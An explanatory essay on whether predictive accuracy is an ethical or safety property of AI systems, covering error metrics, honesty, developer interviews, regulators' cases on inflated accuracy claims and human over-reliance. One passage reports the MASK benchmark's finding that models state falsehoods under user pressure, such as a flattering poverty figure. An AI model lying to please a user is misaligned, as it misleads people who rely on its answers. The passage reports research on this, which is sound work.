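# Predictive Accuracy as an Ethical and Safety Property of AI Systems

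## What is predictive accuracy, and in what ways could it be an ethical or safety property?

Predictive accuracy is how closely a system's predictions match the facts. In artificial intelligence, the term applies both to narrow predictors and to general-purpose systems. A narrow predictor does one job, such as estimating from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous or from a bank's records whether a borrower will repay. General-purpose systems, such as large language models, answer questions on almost any subject. Developers of both report how often their systems are right. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, described accuracy as the machine-learning community's gold standard, but said people might trade some of it for another property, such as fairness.

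It is less clear whether accuracy is more than a measure of quality. A doctor who often misdiagnoses patients is a danger to them, which suggests that a diagnostic program's accuracy is a matter of safety. But taking sharper pictures only improves a camera's quality.

### The basic terms

A prediction is a system's output about something its user does not yet know, such as a future event, a diagnosis, or the answer to a question. It can be about the present, as when a program classifies a mole in a photograph as cancerous or harmless.

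The ground truth is the correct answer used to score a prediction, such as the laboratory's finding after a biopsy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows an international standard in defining accuracy as the closeness of results "to the true values or the values accepted as being true". The accepted value is often another person's judgement and can be wrong. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Statistical accuracy*, a page of its audit toolkit, that an accuracy figure computed from badly labelled data is unreliable.

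Statistical accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Most people mean this when they call a system "95% accurate", but it is only one of several metrics, and lawyers also use "accuracy" in other senses. ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance now under review after a change in the law, describes the overall figure as "not a particularly useful measure" until someone breaks it down into false positives and false negatives. A program that checks moles for cancer produces a false positive when it flags a harmless mole and a false negative when it passes a cancerous one.

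How often these errors occur depends on three more quantities. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of real cases that the program flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition.

### Ten thousand people and twenty melanomas

For example, in an invented population of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, so the base rate is 0.2%. Two programs examine everyone. One always answers "no", and the other has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

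| | Always answers "no" | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 18 |
| Melanomas missed (false negatives) | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 0 | 499 |
| Healthy people correctly left unflagged | 9,980 | 9,481 |
| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Share of alarms that are real (precision) | no alarms | 3.5% |
| Share of "no" answers that are right (negative predictive value) | 99.8% | 99.98% |

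By statistical accuracy the useless program wins by almost five percentage points. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Statistical accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many people fall into each group:

statistical accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The second program's accuracy is 0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.95. Sensitivity, the figure someone with melanoma would care about, contributes less than 0.2 percentage points to the total.

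People are also surprised that only 3.5% of the program's alarms are real. It wrongly flags just one healthy person in twenty, but there are 9,980 healthy people, so it raises 499 false alarms and only 18 real ones. At a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have melanoma, the same program would raise 1,800 real alarms and 400 false ones. There, 82% of its alarms would be real, because melanoma is far more common among the patients.

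*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) opens with a real skin cancer app advertised at "99.8% accuracy" and points out that a program that always predicted no melanoma could score about as well in the general population. The advertised figure is actually a negative predictive value. The headline of Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) continues "in ruling out cancer", and Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024) gives 99.8% as the negative predictive value of the tool, called DERM, against 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face. That comparison is informative if the two groups of patients were alike. The 99.8% alone is much less informative, since the program that always answers "no" has the same negative predictive value in the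 invented population. Patients who reach a tool like DERM presumably have a suspicious mole already, which would make cancer more common among them and the same figure harder to achieve.

Researchers have devised summary metrics that are less misleading. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and it is 50% for the first program in the table and 92.5% for the second. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and it is only 0.07 out of 1 for the second program because so few of its alarms are real. The two metrics therefore give opposite impressions of the second program. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choosing between such metrics is partly a moral decision, because each reflects a view of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

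Many programs give a probability and leave someone else to decide where to draw the line between "yes" and "no". Such a program is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration helps a user decide when to trust a prediction and when to check it. But a program that gave every one of the 10,000 people a 0.2% chance of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated and still help nobody, because it would lack discrimination, the ability to give real cases higher scores than non-cases. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

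Most of this carries over to a language model answering questions. The prediction is the answer, the ground truth is a reference answer, and statistical accuracy is the share of answers that match. One complication is that the model may abstain, or decline to answer, because it is too uncertain. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 57 right is 95% accurate on the questions it answered and 57% accurate on the whole set. A developer can honestly report either number if the reader knows which it is.

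### Accuracy, reliability, safety and honesty

People often use accuracy as a stand-in for three other properties, and a system can have it without having them.

Reliability means performing as intended consistently, across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies it in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose one agent always solves the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two, while a second agent solves each of the ten tasks four times out of five, failing unpredictably. Both are 80% accurate, but a user can learn which two tasks to do by hand only with the first agent. The paper measures consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36.

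Accuracy and reliability have also diverged in practice. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on general-assistant tasks. Calibration, which the team counts as part of reliability, did improve noticeably. The study used only two sets of tasks, one of them cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in it, so it provides limited evidence about the whole industry.

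Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the software, people and setting taken together. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong action follows, although no component appears to have failed on its own. They present this as a reliability failure, but it is also a safety failure if the machine can injure someone. A test of how accurately the model summarises documents would not have caught it.

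An AI system is honest when it states what it holds to be true, whether or not that is correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions, and counts the model as lying when it contradicts that answer under pressure. One test item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model answers 11.4% to a neutral question but gives a lower figure when a user wants a flattering press statement, it is being dishonest even though its belief is accurate. A model that answers 9% both times is wrong but not lying. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls this second kind of falsehood "incompetence", and adds that honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

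Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the test scenarios were designed to induce lying, so the results are a poor guide to how often current systems lie in ordinary use. They are still evidence against treating a high accuracy score as a sign of honesty.

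### Five ways in which accuracy might count

Even if accuracy is none of these things, it might still matter morally, either in its own right or through its effects. There are at least five positions on this, and they differ over what an improvement is worth. Suppose the developer of the second melanoma program raises its sensitivity from 90% to 95% and changes nothing else, so that it finds 19 of the 20 melanomas instead of 18.

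Accuracy may count as a means of preventing harm. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, lists accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as technical objectives that a team must prioritise for its system to function safely. NIST likewise holds that deploying inaccurate systems creates and increases risk. On this view, detecting one more melanoma matters because a person who would have gone untreated may now get treatment. An equal gain in accuracy would matter very little in a program that recommends films. The value of a gain depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on what people do with the prediction.

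Predictive accuracy may instead be a minimum condition for using a system. NIST puts "valid and reliable", a heading that includes accuracy, at the base of its diagram of trustworthy AI and calls it a necessary condition for trustworthiness. The ICO observes that some AI systems are not statistically accurate enough to justify their use, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a new version of a melanoma detector raises its sensitivity from 90% to 95%. If the minimum was 90%, the improvement is welcome but was not required; if it was 95%, the developer should not have released the earlier version. A system that meets the minimum may still be wrong to use, such as a very accurate program for picking out peaceful protesters from a crowd.

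Third, accuracy may be owed to the person a prediction is about. This shifts attention from totals to individuals, such as the one remaining patient whose melanoma the program misses and each of the 499 people it wrongly alarms. The ICO ties statistical accuracy to fairness, which in data protection means handling information about people in ways they would reasonably expect and without unjustified adverse effects on them. It asks organisations to record predictions about a person as "statistically informed guesses" rather than facts, and it notes that a person affected by a wrong inference may ask for a correction to be added beside it in the record. Someone who holds this view can say that a false entry marking a woman as a likely defaulter wrongs her even if no lender ever looks at it, whereas someone who cares about accuracy only for the harm it prevents would have no objection until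 a lender did.

Another view is that sellers have an ethical duty to describe a system's accuracy honestly. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against Workado, a company that had promoted a tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint, the tool was 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose content. The FTC's final order allows the company to make claims about how well such products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. This view does not require anyone to build an accurate detector, since a company could sell the same tool as "right 53 percent of the time" without deceiving its customers. The developer of the melanoma program would have to be careful with the phrase "95% accurate" because the phrase is true, but a buyer could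 easily take it to mean that 95% of the program's alarms are real.

The remaining position is that accuracy is product quality, with no moral weight of its own. Ren and colleagues come close to it when they say that better scores on tests of factual correctness show greater knowledge, not moral virtue. They borrow the term "safetywashing" for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Wing's list of the properties of trustworthy AI leans toward this view but doesn't go as far. It lists accuracy and safety separately, and its entry for ethics covers only how people collected the data and how they will use the results. A defender of this view can still be glad about the nineteenth melanoma. She will say that the good lies in the treatment and in the doctors' decision to use the program for it, and that a more accurate predictor of who is likely to fall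 for a fraud is also a better product, whether a bank or a swindler buys it.

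## Who treats accuracy as an ethical goal, and how does that fit with selling a product?

AI ethics guidelines often call for accurate systems but seldom make accuracy a principle of its own. Some place it under safety or reliability, and others do not list it at all. Developers readily bring it up when interviewers ask them about ethics. They also have a commercial reason to care about accuracy, because a system is easier to sell if it is right more often, or if customers believe it is.

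### Where ethics guidance puts accuracy

Leslie gives public-sector teams four principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Accuracy falls under safety, which falls under sustainability. Leslie also has two reasons for wanting accuracy that do not depend on anyone getting hurt. First, he thinks a project deserves public trust only if its team guarantees the product's accuracy as far as possible. Second, he lists "unreliable, unsafe, or poor-quality outcomes" among the harms AI can cause, and counts the public resources wasted on a poor system as part of the damage. A council that buys a bad program for sorting its mail, for example, has less to spend on social care. On this reasoning, even ordinary product quality has some moral weight when taxpayers are paying for it.

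Whether accuracy counts as an ethical duty or a business one matters most when it conflicts with something else. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (Cheng, Varshney and Liu, 2021) adapts a 1991 pyramid of corporate social responsibility. The functional duties at its base are to make a profit, run efficiently and meet performance indicators. Legal, ethical and philanthropic duties come above them, and a company may not compromise its ethical duties to fulfil its functional ones. If accuracy is just a performance indicator, it has to give way whenever it conflicts with, say, fairness. If accuracy prevents harm, it belongs with the ethical duties, and the pyramid does not rank duties within a level. The paper calls accurate, reliable and trustworthy algorithms the most obvious responsibility of AI researchers, but it does not assign that responsibility to a level.

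The Australian government's voluntary AI principles include "reliability and safety", a close counterpart to NIST's minimum condition for trust, "valid and reliable". Under the Australian principle, as summarised in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), AI systems should operate reliably for their intended purpose throughout their life. The summary does not mention accuracy, although it is hard to see how a diagnostic program could serve its purpose without it.

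Other lists have no obvious place for accuracy. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) uses nine principles, which range from privacy and fairness to democracy and environmental sustainability. The closest to accuracy is "harm prevention and beneficence". The paper also summarises a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues, who found eight recurring themes in 36 documents on AI principles. Accuracy was not one of the themes, while fairness appeared in all 36 documents and safety and security in 81% of them. This is weak evidence that the documents leave accuracy out, because a count of broad themes would also miss it in a guide like Leslie's, where it is part of safety.

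### What developers mean by reliability and safety

Sanderson and his colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 21 of its scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. The participants were building or using AI in fields such as health, agriculture and the environment. Each received a summary of the Australian principles beforehand, and the interviewers began with the three or four the participant found most relevant. Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, more than any other principle. Transparency and explainability came up in 18, privacy and security in 17, fairness in 10 and human-centred values in only three.

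Sanderson and colleagues report that participants took reliable operation, as used in the principle, to mean that a system should produce accurate and reproducible recommendations. Much of what they said was about data. One warned that a model with little training data can give strange results in unusual cases. Another pointed out that a disease-risk model built on ten-year-old data no longer represents current risks, so someone has to recalibrate or even rebuild it. A third said that a software bug can produce false inferences, which can lead to "dangerous decisions downstream".

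A few participants had reservations about accuracy as a goal. One said that "the push for accuracy is not always beneficial", because it can make a model so complex that small disturbances throw it off. Sanderson and colleagues similarly argue in their discussion that a team that maximises accuracy under well-controlled conditions may produce a system that does worse in actual use, where data are often missing or wrong. This is an objection to accuracy on a narrow test, and a developer who wanted the most accurate predictions in a busy hospital would have good reason to agree with it.

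Choosing an explainable model can mean giving up some performance. One participant's team had sometimes chosen a model that performed slightly worse because the better one would have been harder to explain. Another said that a developer might pick a "suboptimal method that is transparent" over the best black box. This can make sense even for someone who cares only about correct decisions. A doctor who can trace a high risk score to an entry in the patient's record may notice that the entry is wrong, and so may make fewer mistakes with the weaker model than with the stronger one. But one participant at CSIRO said they needed explanations only until it was clear that a system worked most of the time.

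Other participants described conflicts with privacy and fairness. Removing personal details from the training data protects the people in it but can make the model less useful. In medicine, a team may use data from one ethnic group to get a system working, which leaves its accuracy for everyone else unknown.

The study is limited because all the participants worked for one organisation, and they volunteered or joined at a colleague's suggestion. They had just read a list that included "reliability and safety", so it is unsurprising that most of them talked about it. The counts record only whether a theme came up in an interview, not how important the participant thought it was. CSIRO is also a public research agency, so although it has clients, its scientists are under less pressure to sell than the staff of a start-up.

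*Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics in Health Care* (2023) reports interviews with 40 developers under that pressure at 15 US organisations, most of them at health-care software companies. They were recruited between July 2019 and July 2020, before the CSIRO interviews. These developers believed wrong predictions could hurt patients. Two explained that a patient might go without treatment if a model wrongly rated her as low risk. Another found the work "really scary" because a mistake could kill someone, whereas in other jobs it might mean that someone's Uber did not arrive. Some blamed the technology industry for tolerating failure in a way that medicine does not, and for "hype" that makes tools look readier than they are. One described "sacrificing performance" so that outsiders could examine the team's work.

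They disagreed about who should prevent the harm. Some thought developers should make design choices with patients in mind, while others relied on the clinician to understand the algorithm and catch its mistakes. Relying on the clinician is risky if the clinician is also relying on the developer. The researchers did not set out to measure how common each attitude was.

In August and September 2024, Baldwin and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample of 414 people from 43 countries, about three-quarters of whom had experience developing AI. Accuracy was not among the nine principles in the questionnaire, so the survey did not measure how many developers consider it an ethical matter. It appeared instead as a possible benefit of using AI tools at work. Of the respondents with development experience, 55% said such tools had improved accuracy and 78% said they had increased efficiency. Accuracy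 also came up indirectly in the ethical part of the survey, where some developers said they tested how well their models performed across different populations in order to reduce bias. The contrast with the CSIRO interviews is probably due more to the two lists of principles than to any change in developers' opinions between 2021 and 2024.

### When the market rewards accuracy

A company arguably does not need ethical motives to make its systems accurate. When a hospital's diagnostic program is wrong, the hospital has to repeat tests, treat illnesses at a later stage and answer complaints. It will therefore pay more for a program that makes fewer mistakes, and developers will compete to build one. Patients benefit even if everyone involved is thinking only about revenue.

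Baldwin and colleagues have some evidence that customers hold back when they have doubts about AI. They asked respondents without AI development experience what limited their companies' involvement with AI, and 38% chose a lack of trust. A developer who could earn that trust would presumably gain customers. Cheng and her co-authors hope for algorithms that are socially responsible while "meeting and exceeding business objectives". But Baldwin and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that many organisations saw responsible AI as a way to improve revenue, brand or technical performance, and that many companies gave moral considerations a lower priority when balancing them against efficiency and business goals. A company that values accuracy for the sake of revenue has no reason to pay for improvements in accuracy that don't increase revenue.

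The argument about the hospital works only if the buyer bears most of the harm from errors, but often someone else does. Suppose a lender is choosing between two programs for screening 1,000 loan applicants. It loses $4,000 on each borrower who defaults and forgoes $400 in profit on each good applicant it refuses. A good applicant who is refused loses $1,500, perhaps because she cannot repair the car she drives to work.

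| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters it misses | 10 | 20 |
| Good applicants it wrongly refuses | 100 | 40 |
| Statistical accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Cost to the lender | $80,000 | $96,000 |
| Cost to the refused applicants | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost | $230,000 | $156,000 |

Program B makes just over half as many mistakes as program A and does far less damage overall, but the lender saves $16,000 by choosing program A. So a developer who wants to make the sale should build program A. Competition between developers would not help the applicants, because the lender is the one buying the program.

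Something similar can happen in health care, where the customer is often an insurer or a hospital. One of the US developers cited a study of a widely used tool that had directed resources away from African American patients, and another worried that models built to optimise health-care costs would harm already vulnerable groups. An insurer may want to predict a patient's costs, but the patient needs someone to know how ill she is. If a group has received too little care in the past, a program can correctly predict their low costs and still make them look healthier than they are.

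Even a buyer who is harmed by a system's errors has to find out how accurate the system is. One CSIRO participant recalled a first meeting with stakeholders where nobody asked about the algorithm's predictive performance, because they wanted to see the risk profiles behind the scores. If customers do not ask about accuracy, or cannot check the answer, a developer gains little from improving it and may gain more from advertising an impressive number.

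### Headline scores

Researchers have their own reasons to pursue high scores. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions and labelled every sentence that presented a property as desirable. Performance, which usually meant accuracy or a better score than earlier systems, appeared in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons, and 68% mentioned no social need that the work might serve. Only two referred to possible negative consequences, and only one of those discussed them.

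According to Birhane and colleagues, the papers measured performance by averaging over individual predictions, weighted equally, without discussing that choice. Equal weights can hide failures on a small group of people, as they hid the missed melanomas. Birhane and colleagues also found that authors used words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for better performance. They point out that an author could just as well call a system improved because it had become safer.

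These findings describe what researchers write in papers, which is a limited guide to what they value. Conference papers are short, reviewers expect a comparison of scores, and an author may care deeply about patients without saying so in a paper on optimisation. Two annotators labelling the same paper agreed 87% of the time, although agreement beyond chance was only moderate. The newest papers are from 2019, and Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers rather than a random sample. Still, 98% of the papers did not mention negative consequences, and even a large error in that figure would not change the conclusion that most papers omit them.

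The study also connects these habits to business: the share of the papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. That does not mean companies caused the emphasis on performance, since academics valued it too. A later project built on the same method, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), also treats performance and "Fairness, Bias, Privacy & Ethics" as separate values. Its categories came from 100 abstracts across computer science, so the separation is not unique to two conferences.

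An advertisement that quotes a high accuracy score from a paper can mislead customers even if no one has lied. Cheng and colleagues explain that researchers who report an accuracy figure assume their test data resemble the population on which the system will be used. If the data do not, the model can score well at first and get worse as more cases come in. Customers usually see only the figure, even though the researchers may know about the assumption.

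### Regulators and exaggerated claims

The FTC's case against Workado, the company with the "98 percent" detector of AI-written text, involved this kind of mismatch. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the developers of the underlying model had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing. The detector may have been quite good at that task, but Workado's customers were mostly submitting marketing content.

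The 53% figure that the FTC set against Workado's claim may not measure overall accuracy. In the FTC's announcement, Chris Mufarrige, director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The announcement describes 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but the published analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-generated non-academic text. If the testers used only AI-generated text, the figure is the detector's sensitivity and doesn't measure how often the detector flags human writing. A coin toss would also flag about half of the human texts, so a detector that caught 53% of AI texts and almost never flagged human writing would be much more useful, although its accuracy on AI texts would still be far below 98%.

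The Commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Besides limiting what Workado can claim, the order requires the company to keep its evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The terms the FTC lists include no payment for past sales, but each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Mufarrige also said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach consumers. This supports the idea that market and ethical incentives coincide, provided that someone polices the claims. An honest company that advertises 85% accuracy will lose customers to a dishonest one that advertises 98%, unless they can tell the difference.

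Texas brought a similar case in medicine. In September 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. According to his office, at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. Hallucinations are false or misleading statements generated by the AI. Paxton's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the safety of the products.

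Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. The company told Healthcare Dive that it checked a random sample of its summaries by having a second AI flag possible severe hallucinations for a physician to review. It also said the industry had no standard way of classifying such errors. The attorney general's office did not respond when the outlet asked how it had investigated, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

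But a severe-error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident of it, physicians would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries without finding a single severe error. In the procedure Pieces described, the physicians see only what the second AI flags. If that AI missed half of the severe errors, the true rate would be about twice the measured one, even if the physicians never made a mistake.

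The settlement with Pieces also included no financial penalty. For five years, the company must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it uses in marketing, and tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. It can ask to end the arrangement after one year. These terms go further than a ban on false claims, because a hospital that knows how Pieces calculated a figure can decide whether to believe it. Paxton said companies selling AI for high-risk settings owe transparency to the public as well as to their clients.

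But neither settlement requires a more accurate product, and the people most affected by the errors may never see the disclosures. A patient does not choose the software that summarises her records, so she depends on the hospital to read the disclosures. A freelance writer who loses a job because a detector wrongly flagged her article was never Workado's customer. She would still have lost the job if Workado had advertised the detector's accuracy correctly and her client had not read the figure.

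## Does a more accurate system cause less harm?

A detector that made fewer mistakes might have saved the freelance writer's job, though honest advertising would not have. The usual argument for treating accuracy as a safety property starts from cases like hers. Wrong predictions cause harm, and a more accurate system makes fewer of them, so replacing a less accurate system with a more accurate one reduces harm and improves safety if nothing else gets worse.

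Philosophers have often used this argument to defend AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Buijsman (2026) discusses and criticises several versions in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London argued that doctors should not give up accuracy for explainability in areas where nobody understands the underlying causes, because patients would then face more missed diseases and unnecessary tests. Medicine has often relied on treatments without knowing why they work, and London saw no reason to hold AI to a higher standard.

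Durán and Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021, but they ask for more than a good test score. They would reject a program that rates people's "criminality" from photographs of their faces, however well it scored, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality.

The argument that a more accurate system causes less harm is hard to dispute when only the accuracy changes. Suppose a hospital replaces a blood test that misses 10% of infections with one that misses 5%. The new test raises no more false alarms, costs the same, and doctors act on its results as before. It is hard to see how the patients could be worse off. The objections concern cases where the replacement also changes something else, such as the number of false alarms, the cost, or how doctors act on the results.

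### Harm without errors

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. He takes the distinction from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to find and control hazards in whole systems. Engineers can test the reliability of a single component, such as a valve or an AI model, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the rules they work under. Leveson argues that improving reliability used to be a good way to improve safety, because most accidents involved a failed component. In systems that depend on software, accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended.

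For example, a melanoma program might correctly flag a mole and send the result to the doctor who ordered the photograph, but she has since moved to another hospital and nobody reads her old inbox. The patient goes untreated even though the program and the mail server both worked correctly. Raising the program's sensitivity would not help this patient.

Dobbe's example is face recognition, which has become steadily more accurate and can help people with malicious intent to marginalise a group. The harm comes from correct predictions. A government that wants to arrest the organisers of a protest will catch more of them with a better system. It will also arrest fewer bystanders by mistake, but few people would call the improved system safer. Safety in Leveson's sense covers the people who operate the software and what they do with it, so it includes this harm. Someone who judges the software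 alone could object that this is misuse and has nothing to do with safety.

Correct predictions can also do harm when everyone means well. A surgeon may remove a growth that would never have troubled the patient. Doctors may withdraw treatment because a program predicts that a patient will die, and so make the prediction come true.

Errors can also be harmless, and Dobbe gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast may cost an airline money, but it seldom endangers anyone, because new measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. How much an error matters therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds to it.

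These examples show that accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The same is true of seat belts, which save lives even though some people die wearing them and most journeys without one end safely. Accuracy still matters a great deal where errors are the main source of harm and nothing later in the process is likely to catch them. For example, if someone with an infection gets a false negative from a home test and then visits his grandmother, no one is there to correct the result before he exposes her.

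Dobbe's method allows for accuracy requirements. He wants engineers to work out what the whole system needs to be safe, and then derive requirements for each component. An engineer who did this for a skin cancer clinic would almost certainly set a minimum sensitivity for the program, along with a rule about unread inboxes. Dobbe rules out working in the other direction, from an improved model to the conclusion that its use is safe.

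### What each kind of error costs

If "more accurate" means higher statistical accuracy, a more accurate system makes fewer mistakes by definition. Whether it makes less harmful mistakes is another matter. The two melanoma programs, one of which always answers "no", show how far apart these can be. Harm can be estimated as

harm = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. The 99.8% accurate program, which always answers "no", then does 2,000 units of harm through its 20 misses. The 95.0% accurate program has two misses and 499 false alarms, so it does 699 units of harm, about a third as much as the more accurate program.

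The result depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm:

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Always answers "no" | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 501 |
| 10 | 200 | 519 |
| 28 | 560 | 555 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 699 |

The second program does more harm than always answering "no" if a miss is less than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm, because it raises nearly 28 false alarms for each melanoma it finds. At the specialist clinic, the same program raises 400 false alarms for the 1,800 melanomas it finds, so it would do less harm there than always answering "no" even if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss.

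Statistical accuracy corresponds to the top row of the table, where the two errors count equally. Hardly anyone would weigh them equally for melanoma, since a false alarm may mean an anxious week and a small scar, while a miss can be fatal. But the figure of 100 is invented, and a miss that another doctor corrects a month later does much less harm than one that nobody notices. Reasonable patients could disagree about the ratio, which affects where a developer should draw the line between "yes" and "no".

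If a new version makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other in the same population, its weighted error total is lower whatever positive weights the two kinds are given, so nobody has to settle the ratio between them. When the developer raised the melanoma program's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and changed nothing else, the total fell from 699 to 599. But developers often raise sensitivity by flagging more people. If specificity had also slipped from 95% to 94%, the program would have found one more melanoma and raised 100 more false alarms than the old version, and the total would still be 699. Someone who thought a miss was only as bad as 50 false alarms would prefer the old version.

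Sensitivity measures the share of cases a program finds, so it treats every missed case as equally bad. Suppose a missed fast-growing melanoma does 300 units of harm and a missed slow-growing one does 20. A program that misses two slow-growing melanomas does 40 units of harm. If a new version misses only one melanoma in the same patients, but that one is fast-growing, its sensitivity is higher and it does 300 units of harm. A developer who reports an increase in sensitivity should therefore also report which cases the program still misses.

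### What people do with better predictions

In medicine and hiring, a person usually makes the final decision, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The accuracy of that person's decisions therefore affects the patient or applicant, and it may differ from the accuracy of the system. This is Buijsman's main objection to London and to Durán and Jongsma.

A more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions if its user catches a smaller share of its mistakes. In a yes-or-no decision, the final choice is right when the AI is right and the user follows it, or when the AI is wrong and the user overrides it. If an AI is right 75% of the time, and its user accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects half of its wrong ones, she will be right 80% of the time (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50). If she then gets an AI that is right 85% of the time and trusts it more, she might still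 accept 90% of its correct answers but reject only 20% of its wrong ones. She would then be right 79.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20), slightly less often than before.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and then saw the answer of an AI that was 86% accurate. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Telling people how accurate a model is also has little effect on how often they agree with it. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

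*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, is the best-known evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the correct answers. Each recruiter worked with no AI, an AI about 75% accurate, one about 85% accurate, or a "perfect" one that was always correct, and knew which kind they had. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without feedback. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

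| Help from AI | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always correct | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

These estimates are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application, which fits Dell'Acqua's explanation that people with a good AI stop paying attention. But the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly. The difference in accuracy was only one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06,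 depending on the adjustments).

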